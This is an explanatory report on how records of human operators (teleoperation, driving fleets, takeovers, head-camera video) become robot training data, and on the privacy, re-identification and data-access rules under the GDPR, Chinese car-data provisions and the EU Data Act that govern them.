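# Governing Operator Data Used to Train Autonomous Machines

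## How records of human operation become training data

Operator data are records of what a person perceived and did while controlling a machine or working by hand, along with sensor readings taken at the same time. Drivers, drone pilots, surgeons using surgical robots, and people folding laundry while wearing head-mounted cameras produce such records. Companies, universities and armies use them to train software that does the same work with less human control or none. Roboticists call the trained software, which turns sensor readings into actions, a "policy". In this sense, the word does not refer to government or company rules.

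*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the technique and its best-known weakness to work by Pomerleau in 1988. The recent change is in the amount of data, with the largest collections now running to hundreds of thousands of hours. A recording of a lorry driver's shift shows how to drive a lorry, but it also contains information about the driver and shows passing cyclists.

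### What one record contains

*Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (Schreiber, Burdiek and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, complete example. The team mounted two robot arms on a wheeled base, for about €3,200 in total, and taught the machine to fetch a sponge, scrub a stain off a toilet seat, turn the sponge over, wipe the seat and drive back. One operator moved a second pair of robot arms by hand, and the arms on the base followed. Another operator drove the base from a keyboard and ran the recording. Roboticists call this kind of remote control teleoperation.

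The software stored thirty frames a second. Each frame contains an observation and an action. The observation consists of three camera images, one from above and one from each wrist, plus the position of every joint and the speed of the base. For the arms, the action is the position into which the operator had moved the second pair of arms. Fourteen numbers describe any action this robot can take, six for each arm and two for the base. A demonstration, meaning one recorded performance of the task, usually took about a minute and a half and produced about 2,700 frames. The 250 demonstrations together last less than seven hours.

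The observation and the action differ from machine to machine. In a car, the observation is camera images, speed and sometimes lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses; the action is the steering angle and the position of the pedals. For *LocoManiLab*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave operators a virtual-reality headset and a controller for each hand, and recorded the commands, the humanoid robot's joint positions and the view from its head fifty times a second. Some collections also include force and sound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that force matters because a firmly held cup can look the same on camera as one about to slip.

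The record is useful for training because it pairs what the operator saw with what the operator did. If dashcam footage lacks the steering angle, engineers have to guess how the driver steered.

### Copying what the operator did

The simplest way to turn these pairs into a policy is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the human's action from the observation in each frame. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as ordinary supervised learning. Engineers gather demonstrations, choose a model and a loss (a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse), and adjust the model's parameters to make the loss as small as they can. They don't have to specify the task's goals. In *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that drive among pedestrians, the goals enter only implicitly, through the behaviour of a human driver.

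The loss for one demonstration is

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at moment t, aₜ is the action the operator took, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy assigns to that action given that observation. A frame adds nothing to the loss when this probability is 1, and adds more as it approaches 0. The formula comes from looking for the parameters that make the operator's recorded behaviour most probable. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) derives it by treating the frames as independent, multiplying their probabilities and taking the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum without changing which parameters are best. The minus sign means that the best policy has the lowest loss.

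Suppose a car approaches a parked van from behind, and its policy can steer left, go straight or steer right. All the numbers below are invented.

| Frame | Camera view | Driver's action | Probability of that action before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear road | Straight on | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Van ahead | Left | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
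| 3 | Van passed | Right | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Sum | | | | 2.30 | | 1.18 |

Before training, the policy gave the driver's whole manoeuvre a probability of 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.10. Training raised this to about 0.31. Frame 2 accounts for more than half of the initial loss because the policy had given the driver's action there a low probability, while frame 1 contributes little. Similarly, an hour of driving on an empty motorway teaches a reasonably good policy almost nothing, so developers want records of moments when human judgement differs from the machine's output.

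Real steering is a continuous angle, and for continuous actions *Ratatouille* replaces the logarithm with the squared distance between the policy's action and the human's. Newer robot policies use more elaborate objectives, but they still fit the policy to what the operator did. None of these formulas includes who the operator was or whether anyone agreed to the recording, so that information is lost unless someone keeps it separately.

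A weakness of behavioural cloning shapes the market for operator data. The policy learns from situations that competent people got into, but then has to act in situations that its own errors produce. A slightly crooked grasp leads to a camera image that no demonstration contains, which makes the next action worse, and the errors accumulate. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls this covariate shift and counts it among the main obstacles to trusting such policies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection* cites evidence that in continuous control the errors can grow exponentially, and that changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. If so, part of the remedy has to come from different data.

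### Why robot makers have to produce their data

Developers of language models could train on text that already existed. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, writes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words), and cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the whole accessible stock of good text. Robotics has no such stock because, according to *Teach and Grow* (2026), synchronised records of observation, action, contact and failure do not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) put Open X-Embodiment, a pool of robot recordings from many laboratories, at roughly 1/200,000 of the tokens in a large language-model corpus.

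Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, argues against relying on more demonstrations. Because people must perform them, Rudin argues, the data can grow only as fast as the workforce, while shelves, door handles and packages keep changing. Rudin proposes that robots learn by trial and error in simulation instead. Rudin runs Flexion, which sells this alternative, though a caption in the same article describes a Flexion robot as "trained in part with teleoperation". *Physical AI* points out that a grasp that holds in a simulator may slip on a real robot. Demand for operator data was growing in 2026, but it will shrink if Rudin turns out to be right.

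Because robot data is scarce, much of it is made to order, whereas most of the web's text was written for other reasons, years before anyone trained a model on it. The people collecting robot data can therefore explain its purpose, agree terms and start a record of where the data came from before recording begins. Whether they do depends a good deal on how the collection works.

### Four routes of collection

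Paid teleoperation is the most direct way to turn human operation into training data. A company hires people to run robots through tasks, often in halls built for the purpose. *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes a Beijing centre of nearly 6,000 square metres with more than 150 robots and mock-ups of homes, shops, factories and medical settings. Teleoperation captures the robot's own joint commands, so engineers have nothing to translate, but it is slow and expensive. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) gives rough Chinese industry estimates, drawn from secondary sources, of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, against 100 to 200 for video from a worker's camera. Operators usually cannot feel what the robot touches, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction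 of the recordings ends up useful. Operators do know they are being recorded, since they are hired to make the recordings.

Fleet learning uses data recorded while people operate machines for their own purposes. When a customer drives to work, the car records sensor data alongside the driver's steering and braking, and the manufacturer's software sends back selected recordings to improve the next version. Tesla and General Motors collect data from their customers' cars in this way. The customer has already paid for the sensors. The recordings capture weather, roadworks and mistakes that could not be staged in a hall, but they also capture the places the driver visits and the people on the pavement. Ordinary use of surgical robots and drones can produce training data too. Ukraine's archive of combat drone footage is a military example.

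Takeovers, the moments when a human corrects or replaces an automated system, directly address the weakness of behavioural cloning because they show the right action from a position the policy reached through its own error. Schreiber and colleagues trained a policy on the first 200 of the 250 toilet-cleaning demonstrations, then let it run and had an operator step in with corrections, which became the other 50.

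Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, measured the benefit in simulation. They let a policy fail, restored the simulator to around the moment each failure began, and had an operator rescue the task. Collecting 2,400 accepted rescues took 14 hours of active control. After training on 2,320 of these, the policy recovered from a separate set of failures 29.4 percentage points more often than a copy given the same number of extra updates on ordinary demonstrations. But when it started tasks from the normal position, its success rate was 30.0 points below the original policy's. Mixing demonstrations back in reduced this loss to 16.5 points, but the improvement nearly disappeared under a stricter time limit. One person performed all the rescues in simulation, so the exact figures may not carry over to other operators or to real robots. The results suggest that takeovers can supplement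 ordinary demonstrations but cannot replace them.

A good takeover log also reveals more than a plain demonstration. *Physical AI* recommends recording what triggered the takeover, what the policy proposed, what the human did instead and how it ended. Such a log documents both a fault in the product and the operator's judgement in handling it, so the manufacturer and the operator may both care who reads it.

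The remaining route does not use a robot. Workers wear a camera while they cook, clean or assemble, recording first-person video that the industry calls egocentric data. The video shows the worker's view and hand movements but contains no robot commands. In the conversion process Pei describes, software reconstructs the hands in three dimensions, maps their motion onto the robot's joints, replaces the human hand in the picture with a robot's, corrects the physics in simulation and mixes the result with real robot data. In one comparison that Pei reports, training directly on human video gave a success rate of 3 per cent, while the full process gave 51 per cent. Tracking gloves and hand-held grippers narrow the gap between human recordings and robot data by measuring motion directly.

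Because the equipment is cheap, companies can collect data this way from almost anyone. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the startup Memories.ai recruits gig workers to film themselves and says three frontier AI laboratories are among its customers. Factory workers in India wear cameras for the same purpose. Pei puts pay between about $1 and $15 an hour depending on the region, typically for accepted hours only. Pei also cites reports of collectors who did not know how companies stored or shared their videos.

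### How large the collections are

First-person video has overtaken teleoperation by a wide margin. In September 2026, *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) described a public release of 100,000 hours. NVIDIA released the same amount two months later but kept another 900,000 hours private, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026).

| Collection | How people made it | Reported size | Source |
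|---|---|---|---|
| LocoManiLab (2026) | Teleoperation by one research project | 9 hours on a real robot, 51.5 in simulation | Wang and colleagues |
| AgiBot World (2025) | Teleoperation of 100 robots | 2,976 hours | Pei |
| RoboMIND (December 2025 release) | Teleoperation | Over 300,000 recorded movements | Zhang |
| YUBI (2026) | Hand-held grippers | 8,434 hours | Pei |
| EgoScale (2026) | First-person video | 20,854 hours | Pei |
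| EgoSuite-Open100K (2026) | First-person video | 100,000 hours | Paxton |
| Generalist (2026) | Wearable grippers | Over 500,000 hours, according to press reports | Pei |
| Human-1M (2026) | First-person video with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000 hours, of which 100,000 public | O’Shei |

At 2,000 working hours a year, NVIDIA's million hours equal 500 years of one person's full-time labour. Pei warns that the collections overlap, so nobody should add up their hours, and that hours don't measure quality or contact with objects. More hours do seem to help. In the EgoScale study, task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the human video used in training grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The table excludes car fleets.

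### Who may have a claim

Suppose an agency sends a cleaner into a client's flat with a head camera, and a data vendor sells the video to a company building household robots. The cleaner is the operator, whose hands, skill and working day appear in the video and whose job the robot may one day do. The agency is the employer and will say that it paid for the cleaner's hours. The vendor organised and labelled the recordings and treats them as goods. Such data is increasingly traded, and Pei notes that a provincial exchange in China listed and traded a dataset for robot training in January 2026. The robot company is the model developer, which has spent money on training and wants assurance that it can keep using the recordings. The client's daughter, who walks through the kitchen during filming, is a bystander. She did not operate anything or agree to anything, and she has no contract with any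 of the others.

A vehicle or robot adds two more parties, the owner and the manufacturer. The owner may not be the person operating the machine, as with a hire car or a hospital's surgical robot. The manufacturer built the sensors and often controls the only practical way to get the data out. One company can be several of these parties at once. For example, a car maker that trains its own driving software is both manufacturer and model developer.

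European data protection law has terms for sorting such claims, most of them in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Personal data is any information relating to a living person who can be identified, either directly or by combining that information with other information. A record can therefore be personal data without containing a name. A route that begins at the same house every morning may be enough to identify someone. The controller is whoever decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data, even if someone else owns the camera. Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller. In the example, the vendor and the robot company could each be a controller.

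A controller needs a legal ground for processing personal data, and the GDPR offers six. The most familiar is consent, which must be a free, specific, informed and unambiguous choice made by a clear act. The person may withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. Another ground, legitimate interests, allows a controller to proceed without asking people first, though they can object. The controller must have a genuine and lawful interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, which may outweigh it.

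These definitions do not establish who controls a record made in the cleaner's kitchen, a car, a factory or an operating theatre. They also do not determine whose consent counts when the operator, the owner and the bystander are different people, or who can check how a developer used a recording after buying it. If the cleaner later withdraws, the vendor can delete the video, but the robot's policy has already been trained on it.

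## Who can be recognised in the records

Operator data usually carries no name, but European data protection law (the GDPR) still covers a recording if someone could work out whose hands or whose street it shows. If nobody could, the GDPR does not apply. The company then needs no legal ground for using the recording, and does not have to give anyone a copy or delete it if an operator changes their mind.

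### Identified, pseudonymous and anonymous data

Suppose a vendor stores a year of cleaning demonstrations. The data is identified if each recording includes the cleaner's name, a staff number or a clear picture of the cleaner's face. If the vendor replaces the name with "operator 17" and keeps the list of names separately, the data is pseudonymous. It is still personal data under the GDPR, because the vendor can use the list to identify the cleaner. Data is anonymous only when nobody is reasonably likely to be able to link it to a person, given the cost, time and technology available. Destroying the list does not make the data anonymous if the cleaner can still be identified from the recordings themselves.

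A file can therefore stop being anonymous simply because recognition software improves. Whether it counts as personal data can also depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that pseudonymous data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people in it. The case was between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks. The organisation that keeps the list linking pseudonyms to people still holds personal data, and must still tell those people who receives the file. So the same demonstrations can be personal data at the vendor and arguably not at the robot company that buys them. The robot company's position then depends on whether the operators' movements are enough to identify them without the list.

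CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for robot makers, warns that data without colour pictures is not necessarily anonymous. Point clouds from a laser scanner show people's silhouettes and how they walk. When a worker guides a robot arm by hand to teach it, the sensors in its joints record the worker's movements. The guide adds that blurring a copy does not make the data anonymous while the company keeps the original.

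The GDPR sets stricter rules for biometric data when it is used to identify a person uniquely. According to CMS, these rules generally do not cover a robot that merely detects a person and brakes. By the same reasoning, they would not normally cover training a robot on a cleaner's hand movements, but they would cover running recognition software on the same files.

### Drivers in a car's sensor log

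Researchers had shown by 2016 that they could tell a car's drivers apart without a camera. For *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting* (2016), Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues had 15 volunteers drive the same 2009 saloon, first through manoeuvres in a car park and then around a loop of about 50 miles in and near Seattle. The team logged signals that the car's components already send one another over its internal network, the CAN bus, including pedal positions, steering angle, speed and engine torque.

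The researchers cut the logs into three-second windows and computed 48 statistics for each signal in each window, such as its minimum, its spread and how fast it fluctuated. They then trained classifiers to tell each pair of drivers apart, and predicted the driver who won the most pairwise comparisons. They trained on nine tenths of each person's data and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held out each time.

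The method recognised all 15 drivers when it used all the signals from the open road. The brake pedal alone gave 87.33 per cent accuracy on the first stretch of open road, which took about a quarter of an hour, and 100 per cent on the longer stretch that followed. The accelerator pedal gave only 31.33 per cent, even with all the data. Guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

Training and test windows mostly came from the same afternoon's drive, which makes recognition easier. As a partial check, one driver made five more round trips on other days and other roads, and the method recognised that driver with 91 per cent accuracy. When the team removed this driver from the training data, the classifier spread its answers across the remaining 14 drivers with very low confidence, rather than assigning the trips to the most similar one. The check covered only one person, so it is weak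 evidence that a driving style stays stable.

Some of the uses that Enev and colleagues imagined require telling only a few drivers apart. An insurer might want to know whether the parent or the teenager was driving at night, and the police might want to know whether the owner or a friend ran a red light. Picking one customer out of a manufacturer's fleet is far harder, and later work has not tested it. Kidmose, Kidmose and Zou (2025) reviewed six open datasets for recognising drivers in *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus*. The largest had 19 drivers, and most used one car on a fixed route. Their own dataset, which they want to use against car theft, adds 16 drivers in four cars and includes everyday journeys. As of 2025, the evidence supports recognising a driver within a family or a small depot.

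Journeys that keep starting at the same house are a simpler way to identify a driver, and deleting the satellite coordinates may not prevent this. In *CAN-Trace Attack*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) reconstructed journeys from only the car's speed and accelerator pedal position. Their software turned these two signals into a graph of the drive and searched the road network for a match. It succeeded in up to 90.59 per cent of cases in an urban area and 99.41 per cent in a suburban one. A developer who trains driving software by behavioural cloning cannot remove these signals, because they are part of what the policy has to learn.

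### Headset operators

The largest of these tests, *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023), drew on about 2.7 million recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a video game in which the player slices approaching blocks with two virtual swords. The recordings give the position and orientation of the player's head and both hands, usually 60 to 144 times a second. The researchers trained a model on about five minutes of movement per person and tested it on separate sessions, nearly always from other days. The model picked the right player out of the whole pool 94.33 per cent of the time from 100 seconds of movement, and 48.45 per cent of the time from two seconds.

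| People to choose among | Signal | Accuracy | Chance of a correct guess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Brake pedal, first stretch of open road | 87.33% | 6.7% | Enev and colleagues |
| 15 | All logged car signals, open road | 100% | 6.7% | Enev and colleagues |
| 274 | Sensors in a specially equipped van (2007) | 76.8% | 0.4% | Earlier work cited by Enev and colleagues |
| 511 | Headset and controllers, five minutes (2020) | 95% | 0.2% | Earlier work cited by Nair and colleagues |
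| 55,541 | Headset and controllers, 10 seconds | 73.20% | 0.002% | Nair and colleagues |
| 55,541 | Headset and controllers, 100 seconds | 94.33% | 0.002% | Nair and colleagues |

The model used 232 numbers for each sliced block. Most summarise how the head and hands moved in the second before the cut and the second after it; the rest describe the block and the cut. Some are effectively body measurements, since the highest point the headset reaches indicates the player's height. Nair and colleagues estimate that height and arm length provide about 12 bits of information, enough to distinguish roughly 2¹², or 4,000, people. Identifying one person among 55,541 takes log₂ 55,541, or about 15.8 bits. The rest must come from how people move. Movement made up 73.9 per cent of the information the model used, and body measurements made up 22.9 per cent.

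Practice made players easier to recognise. The model identified those with 100 or more recordings over 99.5 per cent of the time, which the team attributes to settled muscle memory. A paid teleoperator who folds the same shirt all day is probably more like these experienced players than the beginners.

The result has limits that matter for robots. Everyone in the study was reacting to the same kind of block in the same game, the right player was always among the candidates, and the model matched recordings to game accounts rather than legal names. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) tested several commercial games, with 30 people in each. Its classifiers identified people well but appeared to be specific to each game, and they needed earlier recordings of each person. Someone's public game replays may therefore be of little use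 for finding that person in a robot dataset.

Headset teleoperation, as in the LocoManiLab project, nevertheless records much the same signal as the game, because operators use the same kind of headset and hand controllers. Software converts their hand movements into robot movements, and the conversion can be quite direct. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), operators watched a flat screen instead of wearing a headset. The software tracked their hands, mapped their finger movements onto a robot hand at a fixed scale with no smoothing over time, and logged the command at every step. Fitting a human hand to a robot's joints may discard some body measurements, but such a log can still preserve the operator's pace, hesitations and habitual paths.

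*TRIP-Bag* (2026), which describes a portable teleoperation kit, contains a hint that such habits survive. When several people used two robot arms to split an egg in the same place with the same settings, each person brought the arms together in a different zone. But one person's zone also shifted between locations, because the height of the equipment changed their posture. The researchers did not try to identify anyone. They count the differences as an advantage because varied demonstrations tend to make a policy more robust, but the same differences may also make operators easier to tell apart.

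None of these works repeats the Beat Saber experiment on robot demonstrations. But an employer would find it much easier to identify people than the game researchers did. A collection hall might have dozens of operators repeating the same tasks, and the employer already holds recordings with their names attached. Until someone shows otherwise, it is sensible to treat headset logs as identifiable within a known workforce.

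First-person video also contains clues about the person wearing the camera, even though it rarely shows them. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) divides what this footage can reveal into the wearer's demographic group, the wearer's identity, and the time and place of recording. Anyone who also has ordinary footage of the wearer can compare it with the first-person video.

### One operator under a pseudonym

The operator data in FailPoint-X, Li and colleagues' simulation study of takeovers, looks about as harmless as such data can be. One operator made all 2,823 attempts with a three-dimensional mouse. The collection tool recorded no video or audio of that person, and it stored device actions and timings under a pseudonymous ID. Li and colleagues sought no ethics review and plan to publish every attempt, including the failures.

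The team works in Singapore, so the GDPR's definition is applied here to test the definition, not to establish the team's legal duties. The records clearly relate to a person, since they contain what an employer would call a performance record. They show how long each rescue took, that the operator gave up on 309 attempts from the main set of failures, and that 88.8 per cent of attempts succeeded, excluding simulator faults.

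The operator is also easy to identify, at least for some people. The team knows who it was. Without looking at any movement data, a stranger can learn from the paper that the operator is one of its seven authors. A remark from a colleague would then be enough to identify which one.

The movements may be less useful for recognising people than in the headset study. A stranger would need a recording of each author using the same device. The mouse also limits how fast its user can command the arm to move, which reduces some of the differences between people. Its strongest commands are at that limit of 0.25, while the strongest commands in the headset demonstrations for the same tasks reach 0.71 to 0.83 on the same scale.

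These are personal data for the team. The 2025 court ruling leaves open whether they are also personal data for someone who downloads them, but seven published names make it hard to show that they are anonymous. The dataset's documentation also implies that the device actions and timing logs are personal information, because it lists them and then says that the dataset contains "no other personal information".

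The missing ethics review does not affect whether the records are personal data. That depends on what the records reveal, while an ethics committee considers whether researchers treat their participants properly. The operator faces little risk in this case, because he or she is one of the authors of the paper that announces the release. With 100 hired operators, the same design would produce a table of every worker's speed, failures and abandoned attempts, and the employer could match the IDs to names.

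Removing the IDs would make such a table harder to compile, but it would also make it harder to delete an operator's recordings if they later ask, because someone must still know which recordings are theirs.

### People on the pavement

An operator knows that a recording exists, but a cyclist whom a test car passes may not, and no company can stop every cyclist to ask for consent. CMS concludes that legitimate interests is the only workable legal ground under the GDPR for recording uninvolved people in public places. This ground requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people recorded. Processing images on the machine, removing identifying details before storage and keeping recordings only briefly all count in the company's favour.

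The guide draws on a 2018 judgment about dashboard cameras by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Under that ruling, recording continuously without a specific reason breaks data protection law, but a camera that constantly overwrites its footage and saves only a short clip around an incident may be acceptable. CMS infers that a robot may use cameras to navigate but may not store everything they capture. That limit works for navigation, but a company that wants to train on street scenes has to keep many of them and cannot always know in advance which will be useful.

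Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) shows how a manufacturer applies this legal ground. The notice covers marked test cars that Tesla owns and operates, not customers' cars. The test cars' cameras and other sensors send images and video of the surroundings to Tesla's servers, and Tesla uses them to develop and train its driver assistance systems. It relies mainly on its legitimate interest in doing so, and also mentions its product safety obligations and the public interest in safer roads. Tesla states that the test cars cannot perform facial recognition and that it does not combine the footage with other data that would identify people.

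The notice then lists a passer-by's rights, including access, deletion and objection, but says these "may therefore be limited" because Tesla does not collect the data in a way that lets it identify a specific individual. The GDPR allows a controller that can show it is unable to identify someone to refuse access or deletion, unless the person supplies extra information that makes identification possible. The exact time and corner, with a description of a red coat, might well be enough. The exception does not cover the right to object. In practice, to exercise these rights, a passer-by has to notice the car, find the notice, email Tesla and help it find them in the footage.

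China's trial provisions on car data security, which took effect in October 2021, regulate the images themselves. When a car collects personal information outside the vehicle for driving safety and cannot obtain people's consent, the company must anonymise the information before sending it out of the car. It can either delete images that can identify people or obscure faces and similar details so that little more than an outline remains. The provisions also class outside footage containing faces or number plates as "important data", which brings tighter rules on storage and on transfers abroad.

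This protects pedestrians in China without requiring them to write to anyone, and an engineer or inspector can check it by looking at the files. The protection is narrower than "anonymise" suggests, because a person with a blurred face may still be recognisable by their gait, their coat or the time they regularly walk past a school. The European approach can take these details into account, but the company makes the first assessment.

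### Inside the home

A home robot sees fewer strangers than a self-driving car, but it sees far more of each person. Its map of the rooms shows how the household lives. If the robot gets stuck, a remote worker may look through its camera, and both the view and the worker's corrections can become training data. The owner has presumably agreed to this, but a visiting friend has not and may not realise that a remote worker is watching. Erin Relford, a privacy engineer at Google, argues in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that people near a robot often can't tell whether software or a distant person is controlling it. Relford recommends lights or sounds that show when the cameras and microphones are on.

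Private individuals are exempt from the GDPR for purely personal activities at home. CMS points out that this exemption protects the buyer of a household robot but not the manufacturer, which remains responsible for what it processes in its own cloud.

Manufacturers could limit what leaves the home by sending only the details a task requires. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) tested this idea in simulated homes, with mixed results. Removing a field did not necessarily remove the information, because the remaining fields could still encode it. More abstract descriptions did not always leak less, and a change that closed one leak sometimes left another open or made it worse. These results undermine the assumption that a floor plan without pictures is safe, but the experiments did not involve real homes or repeated exports over time, so they don't show how easily someone could recognise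 an actual household.

Another solution is to keep bystanders out of the recordings. *World In Your Hands* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,045 hours of manual work, recorded with chest cameras and sensor gloves in ten settings that include hotels, supermarkets, laundries and industrial sites. According to its ethics statement, only operators who gave informed consent appear. The team recorded no sound, attached no names or demographic labels, and told participants that they could withdraw. An internal ethics committee approved the collection.

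The statement also says that the team made all recordings in "controlled environments", while the main text calls the data "in-the-wild". Both can be true of a real hotel room with nobody else in it. But a cleaning robot will work in hotels with guests, and a policy trained on these recordings has no examples of someone walking in. Recording only people who consent works for folding towels but cannot work for driving, where the policy has to learn what pedestrians do.

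Keeping bystanders out of the recordings also does nothing to disguise the operators. The dataset includes the three-dimensional paths of their wrists, with a mean error under 5 millimetres in a controlled test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings may contain identifiable biometric patterns. Their licence forbids attempts to re-identify anyone, but this only restrains users who comply with it.

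### What blurring and noise remove

Blurring a pedestrian's face can remove a cue that helps drivers judge whether the pedestrian has seen the car. The pedestrian can still be recognisable from their body and walk, which a driving policy needs in order to predict where they will go. Zheng and colleagues offer face blurring as an option in the public release of their dataset, but their training experiments examine the quality of the action labels, not the effect of blurring. None of the works discussed here measures how much worse a driving or robot policy performs when trained on blurred footage.

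For movement data, the equivalent of blurring is to add random errors to the recorded positions. Small independent errors protect less than they seem to. Suppose a company shifts the recorded height of a headset by a random amount in every frame, typically 5 centimetres up or down. Over n frames, the typical error in the average height is

5 / √n centimetres

Averaging the 6,000 frames in a 100-second recording at 60 frames a second reduces the error to about 0.06 centimetres, so anyone with the whole recording can recover the operator's average headset height almost perfectly. Shifting all the frames by the same amount would hide the height but not the movement, and the Beat Saber players were identified mostly by their movement. Disguising the movement means changing the actions that the policy is supposed to copy.

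*World In Your Hands* gives some idea of how much inaccurate action data harms a model's performance. The team trained one model on 80,000 checked recordings and another on 80,000 unchecked ones, which had less accurate hand positions and less reliable matches between movements and instructions. In simulated kitchen tasks, the model trained on unchecked data did much worse than the other, and overall barely better than a model with no such training. The errors were ordinary mistakes, so deliberate noise may not reduce performance by the same amount. The results still suggest that a developer who paid for millimetre accuracy will be reluctant to give it up.

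Research on defences has grown quickly but has not settled how much protection a given loss of quality provides. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of headset movement data, 100 of which had appeared since August 2022. Protection can start before the sensors record anything, while the movement streams to an application, or before someone releases a stored recording. The headset maker receives the movements before any software can disguise them, and may also control whether the protection is switched on. A buyer of finished demonstrations can act only on the stored recording.

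The review finds that researchers test defences inconsistently. They make different assumptions about the attacker, measure the loss of usefulness differently, and give too little attention to how many people the attacker must choose from. A defence that hides one player among 50,000 may fail in a hall with 40 operators.

Companies can avoid part of this trade-off by processing images next to the camera. In an example from CMS, the sensor reports that a person is two metres away and that the robot is taking evasive action, but doesn't send the image. A robot that only needs to avoid collisions loses very little this way. But a policy that learns directly from images needs them, and a developer who expects to relabel them for the next model has a reason to keep the unblurred originals. While those originals exist, the blurred copy is at best pseudonymous in the developer's hands.

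## Who owns the records, who holds them and who may use them

A developer that keeps the unblurred originals controls them in practice, but other people may still have a right to a copy, and the developer may need someone's agreement before training on them. People tend to call all of these things ownership, but the word fits a recording less well than it fits a spade. Whoever owns a spade can normally keep it, use it and stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a recording, and the same powers over it often belong to different people.

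Four powers matter for operator data. Possession means having the files or controlling the server that stores them. A right of access entitles someone to a copy. A right of use lets someone do something with the files, such as train a policy. A right to exclude lets someone stop others from using them. A car maker can possess a customer's recordings without having any right to train on them. The customer can have a right to a copy but no power to make the car maker delete its own.

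### Control by design

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, is Europe's main statute on the subject and has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products, which are machines that generate data about their use or surroundings and can send it elsewhere. Cars, excavators, factory robots and medical devices can qualify. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, a law firm's annotated copy of the central articles, includes recital 20 of the preamble. According to the recital, manufacturers decide through a product's technical design what data it generates and who can access that data, "despite having no legal right to those data". They choose the sensors, decide which recordings leave the machine and usually run the server that receives them.

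The Act leaves the data where it is and places duties on the data holder, which is whoever controls access to the data, usually the manufacturer. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2024, last updated January 2026) gives an example with two suppliers of car components. One supplier puts a SIM card in its component and receives the data directly, which makes it a data holder. The other gets its component's data from the car maker and is only a third party.

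If a machine stores its data only on the customer's own computers, there is no data holder, and these articles do not require anyone to provide a copy. This applies to a company that buys robots for a collection hall and keeps the recordings itself. The Act also exempts prototypes and the products of small manufacturers, generally those with fewer than 50 staff, which excludes many research robots and start-ups.

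### What a user can obtain

The Act gives its rights to the user, who need not be the person operating the product. A user is anyone who owns the product, has temporary rights to it under a contract such as a lease, or receives a digital service connected with it. The reason given in Recital 18, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, is that the user "bears the risks and enjoys the benefits" of using the product.

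Before the sale or lease, the seller must tell the user what data the product can generate and how to get it. A company offering a connected service must also disclose whether it expects to use the data itself, and for what purposes. Article 3 requires manufacturers to design products so that the user can access the data directly, where this is relevant and technically feasible. This duty covers products placed on the market after 12 September 2026. Where the user cannot access the data directly, Article 4 entitles the user to request it from the data holder, who must supply it free of charge, without undue delay and at the same quality as the holder's own data.

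Article 5 also lets the user have the data sent to another company, unless that company is a "gatekeeper", one of the very large platform companies that the EU has designated under a separate competition law. Alphabet is a gatekeeper, so a car owner cannot use Article 5 to send recordings to Google's robotics researchers, although Google may still acquire the same data by other lawful means.

These rights cover raw data and data processed only enough to make it usable. The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) excludes new information produced by complex processing. Calculating an average or adding a location to a reading does not take data out of scope.

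| Vehicle data | Must the data holder share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Raw camera images and lidar point clouds | Yes | Direct sensor output |
| Steering wheel angle, brake pressure | Yes | Direct sensor output |
| Raw messages from the car's internal network (CAN bus) | Yes | Unprocessed signals |
| Speed, acceleration, location | Yes | Processed only to make them usable |
| Whether driver assistance is switched on | Yes | Status of a vehicle system |
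| Detected and classified objects | No | New information from complex processing |
| Predicted trajectories, lane-keeping commands | No | New information from complex processing |
| Driving scores | No | An assessment of the driver |

Both parts of a behavioural cloning example, the camera image and the steering angle, are therefore in scope. In principle, a customer could obtain demonstrations of their own driving and give them to another developer. For a takeover, the customer could obtain the driver's correction but not the trajectory or steering command that the software proposed, which is out of scope.

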